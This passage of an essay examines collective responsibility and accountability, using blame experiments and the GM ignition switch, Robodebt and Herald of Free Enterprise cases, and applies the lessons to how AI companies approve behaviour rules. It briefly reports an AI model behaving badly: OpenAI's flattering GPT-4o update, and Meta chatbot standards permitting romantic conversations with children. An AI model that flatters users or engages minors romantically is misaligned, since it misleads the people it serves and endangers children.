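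In all these studies, it mattered more whether someone had voted for the unfair split than whether their vote decided the outcome. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues offer a possible reason in their model, where judgements of responsibility depend on both a person's causal role and what the action reveals about their character. A vote that wasn't needed to pass a harmful rule still shows what the voter was willing to accept. A company that announces only that "the committee approved" the rule is therefore withholding how each member voted, which is what outsiders would most want to know.

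Real committees also have members with unequal power, and someone has to draft the proposal. In *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson describe a game they ran in Oxford with 96 people over 20 rounds. In each round, five deciders had £23 or £25 to divide between themselves and the 18 or 20 other players. One of the five, chosen at random, proposed a division. The five held different numbers of the 100 votes, and the proposal needed 51 to pass. Each recipient could then distribute up to 30 penalty points among the deciders at no cost.

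Recipients mainly blamed the proposer. The researchers estimate that a proposer with only 2 of the 100 votes received about a fifth of the punishment for a selfish division, while a member with 2 votes who had not proposed it received almost none. Recipients also blamed the member with the most votes, and blamed that member more as the member's share grew. But they did not add extra blame for holding more than half the votes, which gave the member the power to block every proposal.

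In a second experiment, with 24 people, proposers of an unfair division received 13 to 15 penalty points and the other deciders received about one or two each, even when the vote had failed. In a third, 1,004 people in Britain guessed how five deciders had split £30 between two charities. Their guesses were closer to what the proposer wanted, which suggests that people blame proposers because they believe proposers have the most influence.

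This supports the worry that the public would turn first to a named author such as Amanda Askell if Claude's constitution led to harm. It also reveals a weakness in giving a veto to a child safety department. If the department doesn't object to a harmful rule, outsiders will probably blame the drafter and overlook the department, which could have stopped it. The company would have to record that the department had considered the rule and chosen not to veto it.

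Keeping everyone's role secret did not help the deciders much. When the deciders had kept at least £20, recipients who knew neither who had proposed the division nor how many votes each person had still used about 27 of their 30 points, but distributed them at random. Recipients who knew both used 29. Punishing cost recipients nothing, so they may have punished more than they otherwise would, but the result suggests that anonymity spreads blame onto members who don't deserve it more than it protects the committee.

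### When having to explain a decision helps

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability for decades, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgement. So a company that wants its approvers to think harder before harm occurs may not achieve this by telling them that they will have to explain themselves.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments done by then and concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. This works best when the audience also has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about both accuracy and how people reached their judgement.

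Each condition removes a way to avoid thinking carefully about the decision. People who know what the audience wants can simply say it. At Meta, a reviewer who had heard that Zuckerberg wanted chatbots to be "less restrictive" could predict which recommendation would be welcome. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountability made people more defensive and more likely to stick with a failing investment. Other experiments found that accountability made people avoid risks indiscriminately or pay attention to irrelevant details. So an inquiry that starts after a scandal may establish who approved a rule, but it comes too late to improve their thinking about it. The approvers needed to know when they first read the draft that someone independent would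 question them.

Approvers can be accountable for the process by which they reached a decision or for its outcome. For a rule about self-harm, someone reviewing the process would check whether they read the evidence, consulted a psychiatrist and considered a stricter version, while someone reviewing the outcome would check whether users came to harm.

Outcomes matter most in the end, but they depend partly on luck. A careful reviewer may approve a sensible rule that goes wrong, while a careless one may approve a bad rule that happens never to be triggered. People who answer only for outcomes may also go along with a consensus to protect themselves, or manipulate the measure. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers shifted shipment dates and paid for services in advance, which produced smooth earnings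 growth at the company's expense.

Holding people accountable for their process rather than the outcome is fairer, but they can learn to fake a good process. They may spend their time trying to look rigorous, and reviews may become rituals in which colleagues approve one another's work. In their chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock observe that the experiments emphasise the benefits of process accountability, and they warn of blind spots in that research. Tetlock and Mellers favour considering mixtures of process and outcome accountability. A company could judge each approval of a behaviour rule by the evidence available at the time, and also check over several years whose approvals repeatedly led to trouble.

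### What a signature does

Asking for a signature is the easiest way to make someone feel responsible, and for several years there seemed to be good evidence that it works. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues argued in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* that people are more honest if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. Their most striking evidence came from a car insurer's customers, who had a reason to understate their mileage when reporting it. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom.

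In 2020 the same researchers, with two new colleagues, reported finding no such effect in six further experiments. The next year, the research blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data could not be genuine. In the data, about as many customers had driven 45,000 miles as 15,000, and almost none had driven more than 50,000, whereas real mileages cluster around a typical value. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021.

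The insurance study compared only two places to sign. One of the paper's laboratory experiments also included people who did not sign, and reported less cheating among those who signed at the top, but the journal has since retracted the paper, so that result is unreliable. Signatures are still useful for identifying someone to question, but a company that adds a signature box to its approval form has no reason to expect better decisions from that alone.

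### From students to professionals

Most of these participants were students who did not know each other and had a few euros or francs at stake. The small stakes may matter less than they seem to, because multiplying both the money and the value of what is lost by 1,000 in the mice example still leaves the required chance of making a difference at one in four. However, an approver at an AI company also risks being sued, losing their career and feeling guilty for years. The gain is usually less direct too, since a lawyer isn't paid extra for approving a harmful rule but may avoid annoying colleagues and delaying a launch.

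Repetition did not solve the problem in the laboratory. The charity groups became more selfish in their second round. Bartling and Fischbacher also ran their delegation game for ten rounds, and the share of deciders who delegated the choice rose from 53 per cent in the first five to 66 per cent in the last five. Recipients still blamed mainly the partner. But the researchers shuffled the groups after every round, so no decider could get a reputation for having others make unfair choices. Colleagues who meet every week can notice such a habit and refuse to go along with it. They may also protect each other, since the drafter of this month's rule will review someone else's next month.

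The biggest difference from the mouse experiment is that professionals can talk before they decide. A doctor who thinks a rule is dangerous can try to persuade the others, and two worried reviewers can agree to refuse together. But talking can make things worse if the first speaker is senior and favours the rule.

Laboratory participants knew exactly what harm they were choosing. People who approve behaviour rules usually face uncertain harm, and often sincerely disagree about how likely it is. That uncertainty gives them an excuse the participants lacked, so the experiments could understate how readily people approve harmful things together. It also means that many bad approvals are honest mistakes. The experiments cannot explain these, because they measured selfishness and blame. Preventing such mistakes depends more on whether the person with the relevant knowledge is in the room and whether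 the others listen.

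## General Motors: a safety defect that passed through many committees

Staff at General Motors (GM) discussed a faulty ignition switch for years without realising that it was deadly. The switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and other small cars, turned too easily. A pothole, a heavy key ring or the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbags also switched off, so they would not inflate in a crash.

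GM began selling these cars in the early 2000s but did not recall them until 2014. Its board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who chaired the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall took so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) drew on interviews with 230 witnesses. He then answered questions under oath at a congressional hearing, whose transcript is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016).

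### One engineer's approval

Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved it in 2002, although every set of samples that the supplier, Delphi, had tested that January fell below GM's specification. Fortune (2014) recounts that DeGiorgio could either change the switch and delay production or leave it alone. He signed his email to Delphi "Ray (tired of the switch from hell) DeGiorgio" and left the switch alone.

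Valukas found no evidence that DeGiorgio told anyone else at GM that the switch was below specification. DeGiorgio told congressional staff that he had met his superiors, including the car's chief engineer, in about February 2002 to warn them that the switch would be late. If so, they knew the switch was delayed and could have asked why. The approval file might have shown what they learned, but nobody could find it, and Delphi said it had no copy.

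### What the committees did in 2005

Complaints began almost as soon as the Cobalt was on the road. A GM engineer on a test drive turned the engine off with his knee, and The New York Times reported a similar stall. In February 2005 GM told dealers to advise customers to remove nonessential items from their key chains, but did not write to the customers.

On 1 March, engineers presented possible fixes to one of two committees that considered changes to cars already in production. Valukas explains that this committee deliberately included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, so that someone would notice if a fault in one system affected another. It was therefore the right group to consider what happened to the airbags when the key moved, but nobody made the connection. The presentation listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

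After a further complaint in May, the team responsible for the car agreed to have dealers offer a plug that narrowed the slot in the key, to make a new key with a small hole instead of a slot, and to introduce a stronger switch later. Mary Barra, who became chief executive in 2014, understood from the report that the programme's engineering manager had attended the committee but the chief engineer had not. The plug took months to appear, and a dispute with a supplier delayed the new key until 2009. Valukas testified that the committees ultimately did not do what they had said they would.

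GM also closed an investigation into the Cobalt in 2005. When Valukas asked the people who had been at the meeting why it was closed, each said someone else was responsible. There were no notes, so he could not establish who had closed the investigation or why.

### Convenience instead of safety

GM's engineers classed the fault as a "customer convenience" issue because they believed a driver could still steer a stalled car. Valukas writes that they found it "annoying but not particularly problematic".

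This label determined who dealt with the fault and what they asked. A safety defect would have required a recall, whatever it cost. The committees instead discussed whether each fix was worth the money, as Valukas explained in written testimony for the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014). While the fault was labelled a nuisance, engineers had little reason to investigate the airbags, and without that investigation the label stayed in place.

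Some people at GM probably didn't believe stalling was harmless. In 2004 the company had recalled about 15,000 other vehicles because they might stall. In a 2005 bulletin to dealers about the Cobalt, GM avoided the word "stalling" because it thought customers might associate the word with a safety problem. That October, an employee whose Chevrolet Impala had stalled after hitting a pothole at 45 miles per hour called it "a serious safety problem" and predicted a "big recall". GM recalled that model in June 2014, two days before the congressional hearing.

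Valukas nonetheless found nobody who had recognised information about the Cobalt as safety information and deliberately withheld it. People can avoid an alarming word out of habit without asking whether the alarm is justified, but that is a poor excuse for someone whose job is to judge safety.

### The nod and the salute

Barra told Valukas about the *GM nod*, in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Another witness described the *GM salute*, in which people cross their arms and point outwards at others to show that the responsibility belongs to someone else.

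The two habits need different remedies. A company can expose the nod by assigning each task a name and a deadline, then checking whether that person did it. The salute happens earlier, when nobody has accepted the task, so the company has to settle in advance who must decide. GM did neither reliably. In a passage reproduced by the World Socialist Web Site (2014), Valukas wrote, "No single person owned any decision." The article adds that it was often hard even to establish who sat on the committees.

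Poor records made both habits safer for the people who had them. According to *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014), some staff took no notes at safety meetings, following what Valukas called an "urban myth". A person who nodded and did nothing could therefore assume that nobody could prove what they had promised.

### A change that nobody could see

In April 2006 DeGiorgio authorised a stronger switch but kept the old part number, although GM's rules required a new one for a change like this. Because the number was the same, the company's investigators thought older and newer Cobalts had the same switch, which made it hard to understand why the airbags failed mainly in the older ones. Colleagues asked DeGiorgio four times whether anything had changed, and he said no.

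An email about the increased torque (the force needed to turn the key) did reach five other employees in June 2006. Those Valukas could interview worked mostly on warranties and did not know about the airbags, so they did not see why it mattered. GM's employees had the facts the company needed, but the facts were spread among different people, which also makes it hard for courts to decide what a company "knew".

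In March 2007 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, asked GM about crashes in which Cobalt airbags had not inflated. GM's product investigators did not pursue the question. It went to an investigator who worked with the legal department, and he kept a chart of such crashes. By Valukas's account, nothing else happened until 2009. NHTSA did not find the defect either, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) lists the agency's missed opportunities.

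The answer came from a lawsuit by the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt in Georgia. Their investigator took apart two switches from different years and found that they did not match. GM learned of this in April 2013, but its own expert did not confirm it until about October. GM's decision-makers considered the matter in December but did not decide on a recall for another month and a half. Barra later said they had not received all the information when they considered it in December.

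| | Approval, 2002 | Committee reviews, 2005 | Stronger switch, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed | Delphi supplied the switch, which fell below GM's specification | Engineers presented possible fixes | DeGiorgio discussed the changes with Delphi |
| Who advised | Delphi, through its test results | Engineers from several vehicle systems | No known adviser at GM |
| Who could refuse | DeGiorgio | Unclear | DeGiorgio |
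| Who signed | DeGiorgio | Nobody identifiable | DeGiorgio |
| What was recorded | Emails; the approval file is missing | Presentations, but rarely minutes | Emails and a supplier's form, with the old part number |
| Who bore consequences | GM dismissed DeGiorgio | Unclear which dismissals, if any, concerned these reviews | GM dismissed DeGiorgio |

Automotive News Europe (2014) observed that DeGiorgio has a far larger role in Valukas's report than any other employee. He deserves serious blame, since he approved a part he knew was too weak and then misled the people investigating it. But he was easier to identify than the others because he made his two main decisions alone. The people who closed the 2005 investigation did so in a meeting without notes, so nobody can say how their share of the blame compares with his.

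### Dismissals, compensation and the settlement

GM dismissed 15 employees, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior product liability lawyer, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). GM disciplined five more. Barra said the 15 had either failed to act or not acted urgently enough. GM gave Congress their names in confidence, so the public cannot match most of the dismissals to particular decisions.

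GM at first attributed 13 deaths to the switch. The independent compensation fund it set up, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, accepted claims for 124 deaths (Bloomberg, 2015). That total is weak evidence of how many deaths the switch caused, because the fund was generous and designed to pay people quickly. Autoblog (2015) notes that the fund made no technical evaluations and ignored possible negligence by drivers. Another factor, such as drink or an unfastened seat belt, may have contributed in 61 per cent of the successful claims.

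In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million to the US government. Prosecutors charged the company with wire fraud and with scheming to conceal a deadly defect from its regulator, but deferred the case for three years on condition that GM cooperated and accepted an independent monitor. According to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, the charges concerned GM's silence from spring 2012 to about February 2014, so they did not cover the original approval or the committees of 2005.

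The agreement attached to the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015) protects only GM and its subsidiaries, so prosecutors could still charge employees. Oddly, GM accepted responsibility for a scheme, but no individual has been criminally charged with taking part in it.

Fortune (2016) reported that the switch had cost GM roughly $2 billion in penalties and settlements by 2016. An earlier $35 million penalty for failing to report the defect was the legal maximum, but less than 1 per cent of the company's 2013 profit.

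### Did the report spare GM's leaders?

Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, complained that Valukas had not identified any top leader as responsible for the failures. He had concluded that Barra, her predecessors and the general counsel, Michael Millikin, did not know about the defect during the years of delay. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called the report "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and accused Valukas of leaving out documents showing that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect.

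Critics were also suspicious of the choice of investigator. Lincoln Daily News reported that Jenner & Block had worked for GM since 2002 and that Millikin was leading the inquiry jointly with Valukas. The departments under investigation included Millikin's own. Monroe Freedman, a professor of legal ethics, saw a conflict of interest. Valukas later acted for GM as one of the three lawyers to whom prosecutors addressed the 2015 agreement.

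Valukas replied that he had exonerated nobody. He said the board had asked him to find the facts and recommend changes, and that it was the board's job to judge whether employees, "to the top level", had lived up to their responsibilities. He also testified that the board had not asked him to change anything in the report. The report damaged GM's reputation, and much of the evidence against the company comes from it.

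This is a fair answer to the charge that he whitewashed the company, but it leaves the question about its leaders open. From 2011 Barra was in charge of global product development, and the staff responsible for vehicle safety reported to her directly or through others. Even if none of them told her about the switch, one could still ask why the arrangements she oversaw did not bring fatal crashes to her attention, and whether she should have noticed that those arrangements were inadequate. This is a question of design responsibility, and not knowing about the switch does not settle it. The board was entitled to ask it, but has not published a judgement on each senior executive. Barra had started that job only about three years before the recall, so the same question applies at least as much to earlier leaders.

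Barra accepted several reforms that would make such questions easier to answer. GM appointed a vice president for vehicle safety. It also agreed that staff could close a file on a fault without taking action only if named individuals signed off, and that they could not close a file involving safety because there was no "business case" for a fix.

### What carries over to AI rules

OpenAI's launch of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 resembles the Cobalt case most closely in how the company classified the problem. Flattery was not among the safety problems that could block a launch, so OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against good user ratings, much as General Motors weighed the Cobalt fixes against their cost. A company could reduce this risk by letting anyone who suspects harm send a problem to the safety reviewers, whatever its label, and requiring a named reviewer to explain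 any refusal in writing.

As with GM's committees, the public knows which groups took part in approving Meta's chatbot standards but not what each person decided. However, Valukas could not identify GM's decision-makers even with access to the company's files, whereas Meta may know exactly who approved its rules. No public evidence shows that AI companies keep records as poor as GM's.

Dated versions of behaviour rules show when the rules changed, as a new part number should have shown in 2006 that the ignition switch had changed. But a company can retrain a model without changing its rules, so an investigator also needs to know which version of the model gave the reply.

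People at GM approved a switch that failed the company's written specification, whereas people at Meta approved standards that themselves permitted romantic conversations with children. Even a perfect check of Meta's chatbot against those standards would not have flagged those conversations. Most of GM's delay also came from people who did nothing about a known fault, while a new behaviour rule takes effect only if somebody adopts it. An AI company should therefore find it easier to say who approved a rule than GM did to say who had failed to fix a switch.

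AI companies can also correct mistakes much faster than carmakers. OpenAI began restoring the earlier GPT-4o within days. GM had repaired only about 177,000 of some 2.6 million cars by mid-June 2014, months after its recall began. A company that can withdraw a harmful rule in a day has less excuse for leaving it in place while committees discuss it.

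## Robodebt: an unlawful automated rule that several departments let through

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to claim back welfare payments. According to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*, it wrongly took about A$721 million from around 400,000 people. More than four months before ministers approved the scheme, some officials had written that its central calculation did not follow the law. Australian officials therefore had less excuse than the committees at General Motors, none of which connected the loose switch with the airbags.

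### How averaging created false debts

Australian law bases many fortnightly benefits on what a person earned in that fortnight. The scheme took a person's yearly pay from tax office figures, divided it evenly across the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a café lists a casual worker as employed all year but gives her shifts only in the first six months, when she earns A$1,000 a fortnight. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. Her annual pay of A$13,000 averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the apparent overpayment is 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

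The government then invited people to prove the figure wrong and demanded the money if they did not. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

For decades, officials had used averaging only as a last resort, after an experienced employee had tried to get the real figures from employers and the person concerned. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs the scheme's approval from dated emails. It shows that officials wanted a faster method because tax records flagged about 260,000 people for one year, and the department had staff to review about 30,000. The new scheme would cover 866,857 people and save an estimated A$1.2 billion.

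In late 2014 the department's staff calculated that averaging made debts about 13 per cent larger. This should have worried them, because changing the calculation does not change what people earned.

### How the legal advice dropped out

Two departments had to work on the proposal. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed it. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it.

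Jason Ryman and Scott Britton developed the idea at Human Services under Mark Withnell, a general manager. Withnell reported to Malisa Golightly, a deputy to the department's head, Kathryn Campbell. In June 2014 Ryman wrote that the legislation "is not a barrier". When the two departments first discussed the proposal in October, one Social Services official thought it laughable and another wanted to swear, but neither said so to Human Services. Colleagues of the two officials then asked for advice.

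| Date | Advice or question | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2014 | Social Services' policy staff write that averaging does not follow the legislation | It stays within the department |
| 18 December 2014 | A Social Services lawyer writes that averaged debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework" | Nobody tells Human Services before Christmas |
| 14 January 2015 | Human Services' lawyers answer three questions about online notices and automatic updates | Nobody had asked them whether averaging was lawful |
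| 20 January 2015 | Social Services tells Human Services that the method conflicts with the legislation | Ryman and Britton draft a rebuttal, which Withnell does not use |
| 22 January 2015 | A Human Services employee drafts a question for the lawyers about averaging | Ryman tells her to "hold on this at the moment" |
| 4 March 2015 | A Social Services lawyer advises that at least part of the package needs new legislation | Human Services leaves the warning out of the cabinet proposal |
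| 6 March 2015 | Government solicitors rate the constitutional risk as low | They had considered the power to spend money, not the way of calculating debts |

Human Services therefore could not fairly claim that its lawyers had cleared averaging. Its legal opinion on the scheme did not address the question that mattered. Anyone who knew only that the opinion existed could easily have missed the omission.

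On 22 January, Andrew Whitecross of Social Services told Withnell that averaging alone could not prove an overpayment. According to Whitecross, Withnell did not dispute this but said Human Services lacked the staff to collect better information. That afternoon, Withnell deleted the references to averaging and to new legislation from the description of the scheme in a draft for Scott Morrison, the minister for social services.

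Social Services got the warning about legislation put back. But Golightly objected to how forcefully the department had expressed its concerns, and Whitecross shortened his comments. The final paper to Morrison said that Social Services thought legislation was necessary, but didn't explain why. He signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the scheme further.

Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, testified that Golightly then told her Morrison wanted to avoid new legislation. Morrison denied saying so, and the anti-corruption commission believed him. Golightly died in 2021, before any inquiry could question her. Wilson had only Golightly's word for what Morrison wanted, just as Meta's staff had only their managers' word when the managers cited a "Mark decision".

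On 27 February Withnell told two Social Services managers, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, that the revised scheme would not use averaging. This was false. The same day, on his instructions, staff replaced the explanation of averaging in the cabinet proposal with a statement that the scheme would "not change how income is assessed". They also marked the proposal's checklist to show that no legislation was needed.

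Kimber still emailed Britton on 5 March to say that the proposal had to mention legislation. Britton acknowledged the email, but nobody made the change. Another warning took three days to get from budget staff to Ryman.

The anti-corruption commission concluded that by 25 March Kimber and McBride had realised that the scheme did use averaging, and had come to believe it was lawful. If so, Withnell's lie cannot fully explain why a misleading description went to ministers, because people who knew how the scheme worked let it go.

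A cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals from Morrison's portfolio. Its members worked mainly from short summaries by the finance department.

| | Approval of Robodebt, 2014–15 |
|---|---|
| Who proposed | Ryman, Britton and Withnell at Human Services |
| Who advised | Policy staff and lawyers at Social Services; Human Services' lawyers, on other questions |
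| Who could refuse | Morrison, the human services minister Marise Payne, and the cabinet committee; the heads of both departments could have withheld their sign-off |
| Who signed | Golightly and Morrison signed the February paper; the department heads signed off the cabinet proposal |
| What was recorded | Detailed emails, but a final proposal without averaging or the legal warning |
| Who bore consequences | The government, through repayments and compensation; some officials, through conduct and corruption findings |

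In Bovens's terms, the officials were the actors in 2015 and the ministers were the forum to which the officials had to account for their work. The ministers could ask any question and reject the proposal. But the explanation they received was false, and it gave them no obvious reason to ask for more.

The anti-corruption commission suggested that an independent lawyer give a written opinion that a measure like this is lawful, and that officials attach the opinion to the papers ministers receive. This would stop the people who want a measure approved from summarising the advice about it. The government has since adopted the Royal Commission's similar recommendations.

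### The Ombudsman gets a false account

By the end of 2016 the press was reporting that the scheme produced wrong debts and might be unlawful. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry and later asked Social Services for its legal advice.

Social Services sent the 2014 opinion with a new one from 2017. The Royal Commission later found that the 2017 opinion was incorrect and that pressure on its author had influenced it. An accompanying note falsely claimed that the 2014 lawyer had considered a different scheme. The instructions to that lawyer would have shown that this claim was false, but Social Services did not send them.

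In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. The Ombudsman too was entitled to question officials, and this time the right question was asked, but the Ombudsman did not get an honest explanation. The finding made matters worse, because officials could now point to an independent body that had found the scheme lawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) counted the Ombudsman, the government's lawyers and the appeals tribunal among the checks that might have stopped the scheme but did not or could not.

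### What the Royal Commission found

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, said that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government soon stopped relying on averaging alone. A new government took office in 2022 and set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

Holmes reported in July 2023. In the public volumes, she criticised Morrison by name for allowing cabinet to be misled. He knew that Social Services had thought legislation was necessary, but when he received a proposal claiming the opposite, he did not ask why. Holmes put her referrals of individuals for possible further action in a sealed chapter. Almost three years later, the anti-corruption commission included that chapter's findings about six people in its report, alongside its own conclusions.

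| Person | Royal Commission's sealed chapter, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | Helped to word a proposal that was likely to mislead cabinet | Seriously corrupt: deliberately misled Social Services in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Seriously corrupt: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert, a Social Services manager | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
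| Kathryn Campbell | Knowingly involved in misleading the cabinet committee; later acted to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino, Human Services' chief lawyer | Dishonestly withheld unwelcome advice in 2017 and overstated the case for the scheme in 2018 | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison | May have known the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | Not corrupt |

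Ryman and Britton said they saw no difference in principle between the old, last-resort averaging and automatic averaging. Both inquiries accepted that the two officials believed this, but it was a bad mistake, because the old method began with a search for the true figures. Wilson said the wording of the proposal and its checklist had persuaded her in 2015 that Human Services had given up averaging. That may explain why she did not object then, but it does not excuse what she told the Ombudsman two years later.

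Morrison said he had relied on the departments' final advice, and that departments often disagreed at first before settling their differences. The anti-corruption commission agreed that a minister with 51 proposals had to rely on such advice. It said that if Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him that Social Services now understood the scheme better. Holmes thought Wilson would have told him that Human Services had dropped averaging.

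Either answer would have reassured him, so his question might not have stopped the scheme. It would still have been useful, because somebody would have had to give a reason for the change of view, and Wilson's answer would have committed Human Services to a scheme without averaging. The two inquiries also applied different standards, and a minister could fail Holmes's but pass the anti-corruption commission's. Holmes asked whether Morrison had done a minister's job, and the commission asked whether he had been dishonest.

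### Repayments, conduct findings and a refusal to investigate

Bovens describes four ways to hold someone to account when many people have contributed to a decision. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual according to what they did. Bovens sees the last as the fairest, but it requires a forum that can find out who did what. For Robodebt, Australia used all of these except blaming every member equally.

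The organisation paid first. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all averaged debts to zero, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's banking and insurance regulator. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion. Most of this was refunds or cancellations of debts people had never owed, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle a further claim, which relied on evidence from the Royal Commission. All this money came from taxpayers, including people the scheme had wronged.

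Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020. He stayed in office until his party lost the 2022 election.

In September 2024, after the Royal Commission, the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times in all. It attributed 12 breaches to Campbell and 13 to her successor, Renée Leon, including misrepresenting legal advice and delaying advice to the minister. Both disputed the findings. The Public Service Commission could punish only people who still worked in the public service. Campbell and Leon had left, so although they had explained their conduct, the commission could only criticise them.

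The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first refused to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it. In June 2024 it argued that it was unlikely to "obtain significant new evidence", according to The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024). Curtis, in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, adds that the commission could not impose sanctions or make recommendations that Holmes had not already made. In Bovens's terms, the forum was missing at this stage, because the body entitled to question the six people declined to do so.

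Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* recounts that hundreds of people complained about the refusal. The commission's own overseer, an Inspector, found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The commission then appointed Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, to reconsider the refusal, and in February 2025 he decided that the commission should investigate all six. Without the Inspector, the refusal would probably have stood, which illustrates Thompson's worry that overseers need overseers of their own.

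The new investigation ended in March 2026 with findings of serious corruption against Withnell and Wilson, who had both retired. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors because it lacked enough evidence that a criminal court would accept. It had obtained key admissions by compelling witnesses to answer, and prosecutors cannot use those admissions.

Penny Allman-Payne, a Greens senator, complained to SBS that ministers and heads of departments had escaped accountability. The commission agreed that there had been serious maladministration. It quoted Justice Bernard Murphy, who had approved the class action settlement in 2021 and thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable. Murphy saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that between a conspiracy and a blunder "one should usually choose a stuff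 up". A forum that can act only on corruption will leave most blunders unpunished, however large. Allman-Payne was right that accountability was missing, but a harsher reading of the evidence would not have provided it. Australia needed a forum that could penalise people for serious carelessness even after they had left their posts.

### What the power to compel evidence added

The Royal Commission issued 180 notices to produce documents and received more than 958,000, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It also heard 115 witnesses. Senator Hawley had asked Meta by letter for similar drafts and approval records, but Holmes could order the government to hand over its documents.

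A company can search its own files just as thoroughly, and Valukas interviewed twice as many witnesses at General Motors. But in Robodebt, one department told the crucial falsehood to another. Human Services' emails show Withnell removing averaging from the text, but it took McBride, from Social Services, to confirm what Withnell had told him. A review by either department alone might have missed the deception. An AI company would face the same problem if a harmful launch depended on what it had told a business customer or a regulator, because its investigators could not make outsiders talk.

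A company also cannot easily question people who have left. It can threaten to dismiss an employee who will not cooperate, but it cannot dismiss someone who has already retired, as Withnell and Wilson had. The anti-corruption commission could summon both. Its 35 days of hearings also showed that the original refusal had been partly right. The additional documents it demanded from the two departments mostly duplicated what Holmes had already collected, and the important new evidence came from questioning people again.

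Compelling people to testify did not guarantee clear answers. Holmes found it "remarkably difficult to get any kind of consistent answer", as The Point (2026) reports, and the anti-corruption commission was asking about meetings held ten years earlier. The commission also held all its hearings in private, partly to avoid prejudicing criminal trials that never took place. A company's own review could start within days, while people still remember who said what, and could save drafts before anyone deletes them. It would be better at preserving evidence than at judging the company's leaders, because they would usually decide what it may examine and whether to publish the result.

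## A ferry disaster and the law on companies and individuals

American prosecutors charged General Motors over its ignition switch but did not charge any of its employees. After the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, English prosecutors charged both the company and seven people who worked for it, and won no convictions. The failed prosecution eventually led Parliament to change the law on when a company is guilty of manslaughter. American courts have found other ways around the same obstacle to convicting companies. Lawyers are now suing both AI companies and the people who run them.

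### How the ferry sailed with its doors open

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the Herald left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors still open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193, although the inquiry's 1987 report listed 188 confirmed deaths.

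Mark Stanley, the assistant bosun (a junior member of the deck crew), was supposed to close the doors but was asleep in his cabin. Leslie Sabel, the chief officer, was supposed to make sure they were closed, but he thought he saw Stanley coming and went to the bridge. The bosun was also on the car deck, but he had never considered the doors part of his duties. The captain, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge. The company's standing orders told captains to assume that a ship was ready for sea unless an officer reported a problem.

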